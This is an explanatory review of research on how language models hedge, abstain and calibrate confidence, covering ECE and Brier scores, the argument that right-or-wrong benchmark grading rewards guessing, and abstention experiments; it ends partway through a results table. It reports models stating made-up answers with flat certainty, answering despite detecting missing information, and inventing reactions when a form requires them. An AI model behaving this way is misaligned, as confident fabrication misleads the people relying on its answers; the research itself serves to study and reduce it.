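# Definite answers and hedging words: how language models express uncertainty when information is thin

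## Confidence, hedging and calibration

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. It often answers even when it lacks the information to support an answer, and readers may be unable to tell from the wording. Researchers study when models express doubt, what words such as "maybe" and "possibly" convey in their output, and whether those words correspond to a real chance of error.

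*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) begins with a test of the chat model DeepSeek-V3. In May 2025, the researchers asked it for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. The prompt requested only the day and month, and only if the model knew them. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

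An answer's correctness, the model's confidence in it and the confidence of its wording are separate things. All three dates were wrong. They also differed, which suggests guessing, because a model that had learned the date would have given the same one each time. But a bare "03-07" expresses no doubt, and someone who saw only that reply would take it for a known fact. If the first guess had happened to be right, the wording would have been the same, and the model would still have been guessing.

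A flat answer is an answer of any length that shows no sign of doubt. Decisiveness is how certain a statement sounds to a reader, on a scale from 0 to 1. Intrinsic confidence is an estimate of how sure the model is, based on its repeated answers, its probabilities or its internal states rather than its wording.

The birthday test is weak evidence about wording because the required format let the model only give a date or decline, with no room for a "possibly". For a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek an open question, what PGGB stands for. All three gave a wrong expansion, some less flatly than others. ChatGPT said the letters can mean different things in different contexts, and Claude gave what they "most commonly" stand for. A reader could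 learn from these phrases that the abbreviation is ambiguous, but not that the model may have made up the expansion.

### Ways of showing doubt

The most important device here is the hedge, or epistemic marker, a word or phrase that signals doubt about a statement, such as "maybe", "I think" or "it is likely that". A model can also attach a number to its answer ("70% sure"), ask a clarifying question, or abstain, which means declining to answer ("I don't know" or "the question does not say"). It can express uncertainty less directly by giving a coarser answer, such as "sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30", or by naming two candidates without choosing between them. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, class naming alternatives as implicit uncertainty and exclude it from their measurements. Most later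 work has likewise excluded anything subtler than an explicit hedge.

Numerical confidence is easy to score because "25% confident" means the same thing in every sentence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) points out that numbers fit poorly with the way people talk, whereas hedges are easy to include in an answer. Words can also give the reason for the doubt. "It depends on what you meant" and "I don't recall" might go with the same percentage, but they call for different responses from the reader.

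Studies can define "abstention" differently, which matters when comparing them. Here it means only declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of questions that models should not answer outright, counts any response that refrains from a direct answer, including one that expresses uncertainty or adds caveats, so its abstentions include some hedged replies.

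### Kinds of thin information

Information is thin when neither the prompt nor the model's training gives enough to settle the question. This can happen for quite different reasons.

A private person's date of birth may appear in a single obituary or nowhere, while Einstein's appears in many documents. A question about the private person's birthday has a definite answer that the model lacks, so either a hedged guess or "I don't know" would be reasonable.

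Other questions leave out a fact needed to answer them. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not mentioned. The model should ask for the weight, because more medical knowledge would not supply it and a hedged guess such as "probably 50 mg" would still be a bad reply.

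A question is ambiguous when it is unclear what the user meant, for example because an abbreviation has several expansions. Some questions are unanswerable, at least for now, because nobody has a documented, agreed answer, and more detail from the user would not produce one.

Kirichenko and colleagues sort more than 35,000 questions into six scenarios. Three correspond to the missing premise, the ambiguous question and the unknowable matter. The others are questions built on a false statement, questions whose answer has changed since the model's training, and questions that depend on personal opinion. Rarely recorded facts are not a separate scenario, yet they dominate the research on hedging, largely because a question with one short correct answer is easy to grade. Yona and colleagues even filtered ambiguous questions out of their data. Findings about hedging on obscure birthdays therefore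 may not apply to the dog owner.

### How a chat model is made

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The resulting base model does little except continue text. Given the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", it will tend to supply a date, because a date usually follows such words. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually train it on example conversations, then on human preferences between rival answers, and, more recently, on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. For the preference step, they often train a separate reward model, whose scores replace human ratings. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after post-training because most tests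 of language models give no credit for "I don't know".

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce different dates when it is asked again. Researchers can also use the probabilities as a first measure of confidence. In a multiple-choice test the whole answer is one token, so the probability of "B" can serve as the model's confidence in B.

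Confidence is harder to estimate when a model answers in its own words. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so the probability of any one wording is a poor measure of its confidence in the city. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample many answers to the same question, group them by meaning and use the largest group's share as the confidence. Estimates of this type use sampling consistency, the share of repeated answers that agree with a given statement.

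Nakkiran and colleagues used this measure to test Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models on four sets of questions. When base models answered in a word or a sentence, their confidence matched their accuracy well. The match was not reliable for post-trained models, or for base models that wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers suggest that the training objective explains this. Suppose a base model put 70% of its probability on answers that turned out right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from those answers would improve its predictions, and pretraining should produce such a simple improvement. Post-training optimizes for other goals, so it doesn't push models towards calibrated probabilities in the same way. The researchers prove part of this argument and conjecture the rest, but their experimental results match its predictions.

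### Factual calibration

Factual calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often its answers are correct. The confidence can be a stated number, a token probability, the share of sampled answers that agree, or how decisive the wording is. Similarly, if a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) illustrates calibration with 100 predictions, each made with 80% confidence, of which 80 should be right. If a chat model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

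Most models spread their answers over several levels of confidence, so there are several gaps to combine. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, for example from 0.7 to 0.8 and from 0.8 to 0.9, and find the gap in each. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

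If the same model also gave 300 answers at 95% confidence and got 270 right, the second bin would have a gap of 0.05. The ECE, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model, would be (100/400 × 0.20) + (300/400 × 0.05), or about 0.09.

Current models still show large gaps between stated confidence and accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models that answer questions as agents and required each to state its confidence from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol almost always stated a confidence between 90 and 100. In one group of 123 such answers, its average confidence was 98.5 and its accuracy was 82.9%, a gap of nearly 16 percentage points.

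A model can have a low ECE and still give confidence scores that don't help users decide which answers to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but it lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

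The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is sensitive to both properties. It is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The model that always reports 0.6 and gets 60 out of 100 answers right scores 0.24. A second model also gets 60 right, but reports 0.9 on every right answer and 0.1 on every wrong one. Most people would prefer the second model, which has a Brier score of 0.01, even though its ECE is worse, at 0.10 against zero.

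The two measures can also give different rankings in practice. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, but a human tester had the best ECE. The same results show that calibration is only loosely related to knowledge. Claude Opus 4.5 was right almost as often as Opus 4.6 (74.5% against 76.0%), but its ECE was twice as high (0.141 against 0.069).

Poor discrimination between right and wrong answers also means that a model must withhold many correct answers to avoid errors. A common measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues find that published methods mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They then simulate a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets a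 quarter of its answers wrong. The model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce errors to 5% by abstaining when confidence is low. Even at an AUROC of 0.85, it would lose about 28%. Their main argument for hedging is that it avoids this loss, because a model can give an uncertain answer that is more likely right than wrong and still warn the reader with a word like "possibly".

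### Faithful calibration

That argument works only if the hedges reflect the model's confidence. Faithful calibration is the match between the decisiveness of the wording and the model's intrinsic confidence. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a sentence describing Obama as an American politician, "possibly born in 1961". The sentence hedges the year but not the profession, which is faithful if the model's repeated answers agree on the profession and vary on the year. The usual score is one minus the average gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence, so hedging a stable answer or flatly stating an unstable one lowers it.

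A model can have faithful calibration without factual calibration, or the reverse. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about the birthdays of minor politicians and gets 60 right. It states every date without hedging and, when asked again, nearly always repeats the same date. Its wording is faithful because it sounds sure and its answers are stable, but its factual calibration is poor because it sounds nearly certain and is wrong 40 times. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes", and better hedging will not remove them.

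Suppose a model answers 100 questions about dates, puts "probably" before every answer, and gets 60 right. If readers take "probably" to mean about 60%, the wording is factually calibrated. But suppose that, when asked repeatedly, the model gives the same date almost every time for half of the questions and a new date almost every time for the other half. "Probably" then understates the model's confidence on the first half and overstates it on the second, and readers cannot tell which half a given answer belongs to.

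Yona, Geva and Matias regard faithful calibration as the more attainable goal, because a model only has to detect its own confidence and choose words to match, without knowing whether that confidence corresponds to the truth. One reply is that models may hold better information about what is true than present methods can extract, in which case researchers should keep looking for it. Yona and colleagues think the search is worthwhile but doubt that such information exists for the whole long tail of obscure facts. A more practical difficulty is that people who ask for a birthday want the date, and care about the model's state of mind only as a clue to it. A faithful hedge is as good a clue as the intrinsic confidence behind it, which, on the AUROC figures above, is considerably better than chance but far from reliable.

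## The statistical argument that guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues give a two-step argument for why models guess, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday, instead of hedging or abstaining. First, pretraining produces a model that makes up facts it has not learned, even if every sentence in its training text is true. Second, post-training could teach the model to decline, but developers compare models on tests where a guess may earn a point and "I don't know" never does.

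### Why pretraining leads to errors

False training text can cause false output, so Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors and ask whether a model that fits it well would still produce some. A model could avoid errors by always writing "I don't know" or by only repeating training documents. But pretraining would produce neither kind of model, because both would be bad at predicting new text.

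The proof compares writing with an easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements to be judged are true and come from the same source as the training text. The other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If the probability is above a cutoff, the statement counts as judged valid, and otherwise as judged false. The cutoff is 1 divided by the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

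error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

Here the error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration. Most factual questions have far more wrong answers than right ones, so the middle term is small. If δ is also small, the model errs at least about twice as often in writing as in judging.

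Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 false dates, so the cutoff is 1/364, and every date falls just below it at 1/365. The model therefore judges every date to be false. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half of the judging task, so the misclassification rate is 50%. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. If the model gave a date, it would actually be wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

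The factor of 2 comes from the judging task's equal mix of true and false statements. Each false statement makes up half of 1/364 of the task, but a model that wrongly judges it valid must write it with a probability above 1/364, at least twice its share of the task. A true statement likewise appears in the task at half its natural frequency. If a calibrated model gives true statements too little probability, most of the missing probability goes to false statements.

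The term δ is the difference between the share of training text that lies above the cutoff and the share of the model's own output that does. It should be small for a base model, because if the two shares differed, scaling all the probabilities above the cutoff up or down would improve the model's predictions. Nakkiran and colleagues make much the same argument. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, since even a model that had learned nothing and gave every possible statement the same probability would have a δ of zero.

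### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, the share of facts in the training data that appear exactly once, to estimate how many facts a base model will get wrong. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, they expect a base model to give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts.

Singletons matter because they help estimate how many facts the model has never seen, not because models forget what they have seen only once. The method goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose someone reads 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who come up only once. New people are evidently still turning up often, and Turing's estimate is that the next mention has about a 20% chance of concerning someone new. A model asked about that person can only guess or decline.

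The theorem covers facts that follow no pattern, so that no other fact helps to predict them. For any training method, it holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (number of wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

With 364 wrong dates per person, the first correction is about half a percentage point. The second depends heavily on N, the number of training examples. With a million examples, it is nearly 12 points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%. With a billion, it is half a point, and the guaranteed minimum rises to about 19%. The "at least 20%" in the birthday example is therefore an approximation for very large training sets.

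Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model's error rate need not be much higher than the singleton rate. A model that memorised every answer it saw, even once, and guessed at random on the rest would come close to that rate. In the later version of the paper, published in *Nature* in April 2026, they report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the relationship between false answers, singletons and calibration.

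The singleton rate does not account for every kind of error. It is close to zero for the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong. But people usually mention books and articles several times, on web pages and in other publications, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. Some errors don't involve missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D.

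### Why the errors are not inevitable

The theorem applies only to models with a small δ, so it does not show that every language model must make things up. A model can avoid errors if its δ is allowed to be large. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never state a falsehood, but it would predict ordinary text very poorly. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues list "hallucinations are inevitable" as a common misconception, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. They also expect that accuracy will never reach 100%, however large the model and however good its search tools, because some questions have no available answer.

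When Kalai and colleagues write that a chat model should be poorly calibrated, they mean that it should stop imitating the training text, not that it should be overconfident. A model that declined every question it was unsure of would have a large δ, but any confidence it stated could still match its accuracy perfectly.

GPT-4 is the usual example of calibration changing between the two stages of training. In 2023, OpenAI published two histograms of the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions, one from before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and one from after. The base model was well calibrated and the later one was noticeably less so. Kalai and colleagues reprint the histograms as evidence that base models satisfy the theorem's condition. The histograms cover the probabilities of the letters A to D in a model now several generations old, and they don't show whether post-training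 made GPT-4's wording more or less certain.

### Why tests favour guessing after that

A chat model has been through post-training, so the theorem does not explain why it still guesses. Kalai and colleagues explain this by the way researchers grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores 0, so abstaining is never the best response as long as some answer has a chance of being correct. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know".

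Kalai and colleagues show the effect on rankings with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They ran two OpenAI models on it without stating how they would grade the answers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

The model o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it gave wrong answers to more than three quarters of the questions. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, at 21.8% against 20.2%. Its accuracy had been lower because it declined questions on which a guess would sometimes have been right, not because it was less able to answer them.

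Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common such grading is. Nine graded answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams, Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, and SWE-bench, which runs tests on software that a model has repaired. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user solve the problem and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors, so an abstention could still score below a partly false answer.

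The survey is good evidence about what the tests reward, but it doesn't show that the tests caused the guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimize for scores when they choose data, designs and training methods. That is plausible, and the same arithmetic applies more directly to training in which a program rewards only right answers. But they did not train a model under different grading to see whether it would guess less. Their own results also show that the pressure doesn't always lead to guessing, since GPT-5-mini declined most SimpleQA questions even though this lowered its accuracy. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% right when asked the questions plainly and 46% when told to make its best guess, so it had presumably been declining some questions it could have answered.

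### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose to change the grading of existing benchmarks and to state the new rule in each question. A right answer would still earn 1 point and "I don't know" 0, but a wrong answer would lose points. The tester first picks a threshold t, the confidence above which the model should answer, and sets the penalty at t/(1 − t). A model with a probability p of being right then expects to score

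p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore improves the expected score only when the model's confidence p exceeds the threshold t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

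A model that is 80% sure should answer under the two lower thresholds and abstain under the highest. The first version of the paper mistakenly prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which would make answering better than abstaining at any confidence above two thirds. The 2026 version gives the correct penalty of 3.

Exams such as the American SAT have used such penalties to discourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues want the rule in the prompt because the right penalty depends on the situation. An invented expansion of an abbreviation does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. If the prompt doesn't state the penalty, the model can only guess how cautious to be. Stating the rule also lets testers check whether a model adjusts to it. A model that does should answer fewer questions as the threshold rises and get a larger share of them right. Some recent benchmarks already penalize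 errors. AA-Omniscience, by Jackson, Keating and colleagues, has 6,000 questions and a scale from −100 to 100, on which a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0.

Kalai and colleagues tested whether their rule would make a simple method of reducing errors more attractive to developers. In this method, the model answers each SimpleQA question twice, judges whether the two answers are consistent, and abstains if they are not. They tried it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under ordinary grading, the method lowered the accuracy of all four models (GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%), so a developer watching the leaderboard would have dropped it. The researchers then stated in the prompt that abstaining would earn half credit, which creates the same incentive as a penalty of 1 for errors. Under that rule, the method raised all four scores, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18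 to 0.30 on the penalty scale.

### Does the argument explain missing hedges?

The argument is about whether to answer or abstain, and most hedged replies are answers. Kalai and colleagues write that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit to answers that express uncertainty. That is correct for "I don't know", but if the right answer is 1961, many graders would give "I think it is 1961" the same point as a bare "1961".

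The grading prompt that OpenAI published for SimpleQA permits hedging and guessing, provided that the reply contains the full correct answer and nothing that contradicts it. One of its examples of a correct reply names Barack Obama's two daughters and adds that the speaker is not sure and would have to check. A wrong answer counts as incorrect with or without a hedge. A model therefore gains on SimpleQA by guessing instead of saying "I don't know", but putting "possibly" in front of the guess doesn't affect its score.

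In a multiple-choice exam only the chosen letter counts, so the answer can't include a hedge. Where a program looks for an exact match, extra words could lose the point. Most graders also reject vaguer answers, because "sometime in autumn" is not the date the question asked for. Right-or-wrong grading can therefore explain why a model gives a specific date when it has little idea of the answer. It explains much less well why the model states the date without hedging. Other causes of that are more likely, such as reward models used in post-training that score confident wording higher.

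The proposed penalty has the same gap. A hedged wrong answer would lose as many points as an unhedged one, so a model that followed the rule would decline to answer below the threshold and have no reason to hedge above it. At a threshold of 0.5, it could state an answer it was 55% sure of as flatly as one it was certain of. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories of right, wrong and abstain are deliberately simple, and say it would be desirable to adapt evaluations to phrases such as "I would guess".

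### Do models follow a scoring rule in the prompt?

Even for abstention, stating a rule helps only if models apply it. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still answered too many questions that they were likely to get wrong. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

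Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, examined the response to the threshold more closely in smaller models. The main set consisted of 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from successive stages in the post-training of OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The questions came from two collections of short factual questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. Moon used a rule from the 2026 version of Kalai and colleagues' work that is equivalent to the penalty. The prompt tells the model to abstain if its probability of being right is below the threshold, and says that an abstention earns partial credit equal to the threshold. In half of the conditions, Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". These are the average shares of 500 questions on which the models abstained:

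| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding the line greatly changed how often the models abstained, but changing the threshold had almost no effect. With the line, they abstained just as often under a lenient threshold as under a strict one, so the 91% figure alone could mislead a tester into thinking they were obeying a strict rule. Without the line, they even abstained slightly less under the strictest threshold than under the most lenient.

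Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 also had little effect on models with more room to abstain than those at 93%. In four other open models that Moon tested, which abstained on between 38% and 66% of the questions with the added line, it increased abstention by at most 3.4 points. Individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at one threshold should not answer it at a higher one, yet without the added line the 12 models made such reversals on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did so on 40%. Moon notes that stating a threshold might itself change a model's confidence, which would make some of these reversals less irrational than they look.

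A model might fail to follow the rule because it has no good estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. To test this, Moon supplied the probability on 50 questions. Each prompt included the model's own earlier answer and a stated chance that it was correct, such as 80%, and the model had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain. A model that followed the rule would give this answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. On a scale where perfect rule-following scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the 12 models averaged 0.037. The result is harder to interpret for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, which gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this test, but on ordinary questions they still hardly changed how often they abstained when the threshold rose.

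The models did have some usable information about their own accuracy. In a fresh chat, Moon asked each model whether its earlier answer was correct and took the probability it gave to "True". Moon then adjusted these probabilities using questions with known answers and applied the threshold outside the model. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at t = 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, as expected from a policy that takes the threshold into account. At 0.5, this procedure scored clearly higher than the prompt with the added line, which led the models to answer only 7% of questions. It worked less well when the adjustment came from a different set of questions. When adjusted on TriviaQA, it scored worse on PopQA at a threshold of 0.75 than declining every question would have.

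Other studies that changed only the prompt have had broadly similar results. In *I-CALM* (2026), Zong, Li and colleagues told models how they would reward answers and abstentions. Moon, who reviews this work, reports that whether models answered depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors. Moon also reports that an explicit instruction about saying "I don't know" made Llama-3-8B stop answering most questions. In Moon's own experiment, the size of the reward barely mattered. Moon suggests that the two findings are consistent if models react to whether abstaining earns any reward, and much less to its size.

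Larger models respond more to the stakes, though still not as the rule requires. Moon cites a study by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) in which GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose but declined 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) found that frontier models made better choices when the prompt split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. Moon's main results come from models far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, so they may understate how well current systems can use a stated rule. They also cover only prompting, and a model trained to follow a threshold might behave differently.

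## Experiments that withhold the information needed to answer

When a model gives a definite answer about an obscure person's birthday, it is hard to tell whether the answer was a guess, because researchers do not know exactly what the model has learned. Experimenters can avoid this problem by writing questions that depend on a fact in the prompt and then removing that fact. A definite answer is then unjustified, even if it happens to be right.

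### The box puzzles

Some of the simplest questions of this kind come from research on how children learn words such as "may" and "must". Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025) adapted them for chat models in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*. In one story, someone hides a toy in a red, green or blue box. If the story rules out the red and green boxes, the toy must be in the blue one. If it rules out only the red box, the toy may be in the blue one. The model had to choose between verbs of necessity ("must", "have to") and verbs of possibility ("may", "might"). The puzzle requires no world knowledge and very little logic, so it mainly tests whether a model's wording follows the evidence.

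Li and colleagues gave 150 such stories to eight open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. The four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose the right kind of verb in 51% to 72% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The four with 70 or 72 billion parameters did so in 80% to 95%. Qwen2-7B got both versions of a story right only 2.4% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, so it must have picked the same kind of verb for both versions almost every time. Overall, the models did better when the evidence settled the answer than when it left two boxes possible.

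In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) turned the stories into open questions for one small model, Qwen3-4B. In a typical story, a pencil is in one of three boxes, one or two boxes are ruled out, and the model has to say whether the pencil is in the blue box. The answer was settled in 150 cases and unsettled in 300. The model answered every case in three formats. In the first, it completed a sentence that began "The pencil", so it could continue with "is" or "might be". In the second, it answered freely, with an instruction to say "I don't know" if the answer could not be determined. In the third, it gave only a confidence score from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted any score below 5 as uncertain.

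In the settled cases, Qwen3-4B consistently expressed certainty, as it should. These are its wrongly certain replies in the unsettled cases:

| Format | Wrongly certain replies |
|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | 14% (33 of 239) |
| Answering or saying "I don't know" | 27% (82 of 300) |
| Giving a score from 1 to 5 | 80% (241 of 300) |

The 14% excludes 61 replies that listed the remaining boxes or repeated the clues. If those count as free of false certainty, the figure falls to 11%. The 80% is harder to interpret, because the model gave a score without first giving an answer, so it is unclear what a 5 referred to. More surprisingly, the model was wrongly certain more often when it was allowed to say "I don't know" than when it completed a sentence. Perhaps this is because a question about the blue box prompts a yes or a no, while a half-finished sentence can continue with "might be" as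 easily as "is".

Testing one small model is enough to show that format affects false certainty, since the rate changed severalfold while the stories stayed the same. But it is weak evidence of how often larger models make the mistake, especially as Qwen3-4B ran with its reasoning switched off. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that larger models would do better. Qwen3-4B's own rate also depends on the language. When it completed translated sentences, it handled 64% of unsettled cases correctly in Chinese and 44% in Italian, against 86% in English. Mazzaccara and colleagues also connect the false certainty to weak activity in a small group of features inside the model.

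### Larger tests of unanswerable questions

AbstentionBench covers far more kinds of missing information. Kirichenko and colleagues assembled it from 20 datasets and tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. They made some of the mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, so a word problem might become "How many are left?" Their main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Caveats count as abstention, so a model with a low score often answered without one.

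Scores on AbstentionBench ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical diagnosis questions. The leading models did well when nobody knows the answer, but struggled when a question lacked context, was ambiguous or rested on a false premise. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion, whereas larger models were clearly better at the box puzzles. One possible reason is that in the box puzzles the model is told to choose between certainty and possibility, while in AbstentionBench it has to notice for itself that something is missing.

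Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary chat models they were built from. It fell even on mathematics and science, the main subjects of reasoning training. When one of the models, s1.1, was allowed to reason for longer, it answered complete questions more accurately, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

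The researchers also tested Tülu 3 after each stage of its post-training. Abstention mostly improved during training on example conversations and human preferences, then dropped after the stage in which a program rewards correct results. The exception was questions with missing context, on which abstention fell sharply during the training on example conversations. Comparing the same model before and after right-or-wrong rewards comes closer to directly testing the incentive argument than Kalai and colleagues' survey of benchmarks does. But it doesn't fully separate the effect of the rewards from that of the training questions. If nearly all of those questions had answers, the model might have learned to treat questions as answerable.

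A reasoning model may detect that information is missing and still answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the models' reasoning than in their final answers. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured detection and abstention separately. A range of open and closed models did well on complete problems but abstained on only 19% to 41% of problems with missing information. The researchers then trained two open models to abstain on such problems. Afterwards, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected the missing information in 78% of cases but abstained in only 64%, so in at least 14% of cases it detected the gap and answered anyway.

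Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, confirmed the effect of reasoning training in newer models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All seven reasoning models were less reliable at abstaining than at answering, even though the prompt warned them that information might be missing. On average, models from the same families without reasoning training did not have this weakness. The reasoning models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, and much of the rest may have been redundant.

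Tsvilodub and colleagues also report that people did better than all seven models. But the 83 participants had seen examples of both kinds of question and then chose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable", while the models had to write an answer or say unprompted that they could not. Experiments on ambiguous questions show that models also do much better when asked directly whether a question has a clear answer.

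Models that answer equally well can differ widely in how often they abstain. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes a system that answers questions in conversation from retrieved documents. When the documents contained the answer, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-32B performed about equally well. On 97 questions with no supporting documents, Claude said it didn't know 79% of the time and Qwen 24%. All the models in the comparison did worst on underspecified questions.

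Most of these tests used small or outdated models, so they are a poor guide to how often the best commercial systems of late 2026 give unsupported answers. Tests of somewhat newer commercial models suggest that the rate varies greatly between models and depends on the required answer format.

### The form of the answer

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, asked 13 models about a social media post that had 12,400 likes and 870 replies, among other examples. The models saw these counts but not the text of any reply, and had to describe how people were reacting. They answered in prose or by filling in a form with named fields, which is how software often receives a model's output. One version of the form accepted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in every field. Another required a sentiment from a fixed list, several themes and a representative quotation. The table gives the share of replies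 that contained invented reactions, for the four commercial models and two of the nine open ones:

| Model | Prose | Form with "insufficient evidence" | Form with required answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
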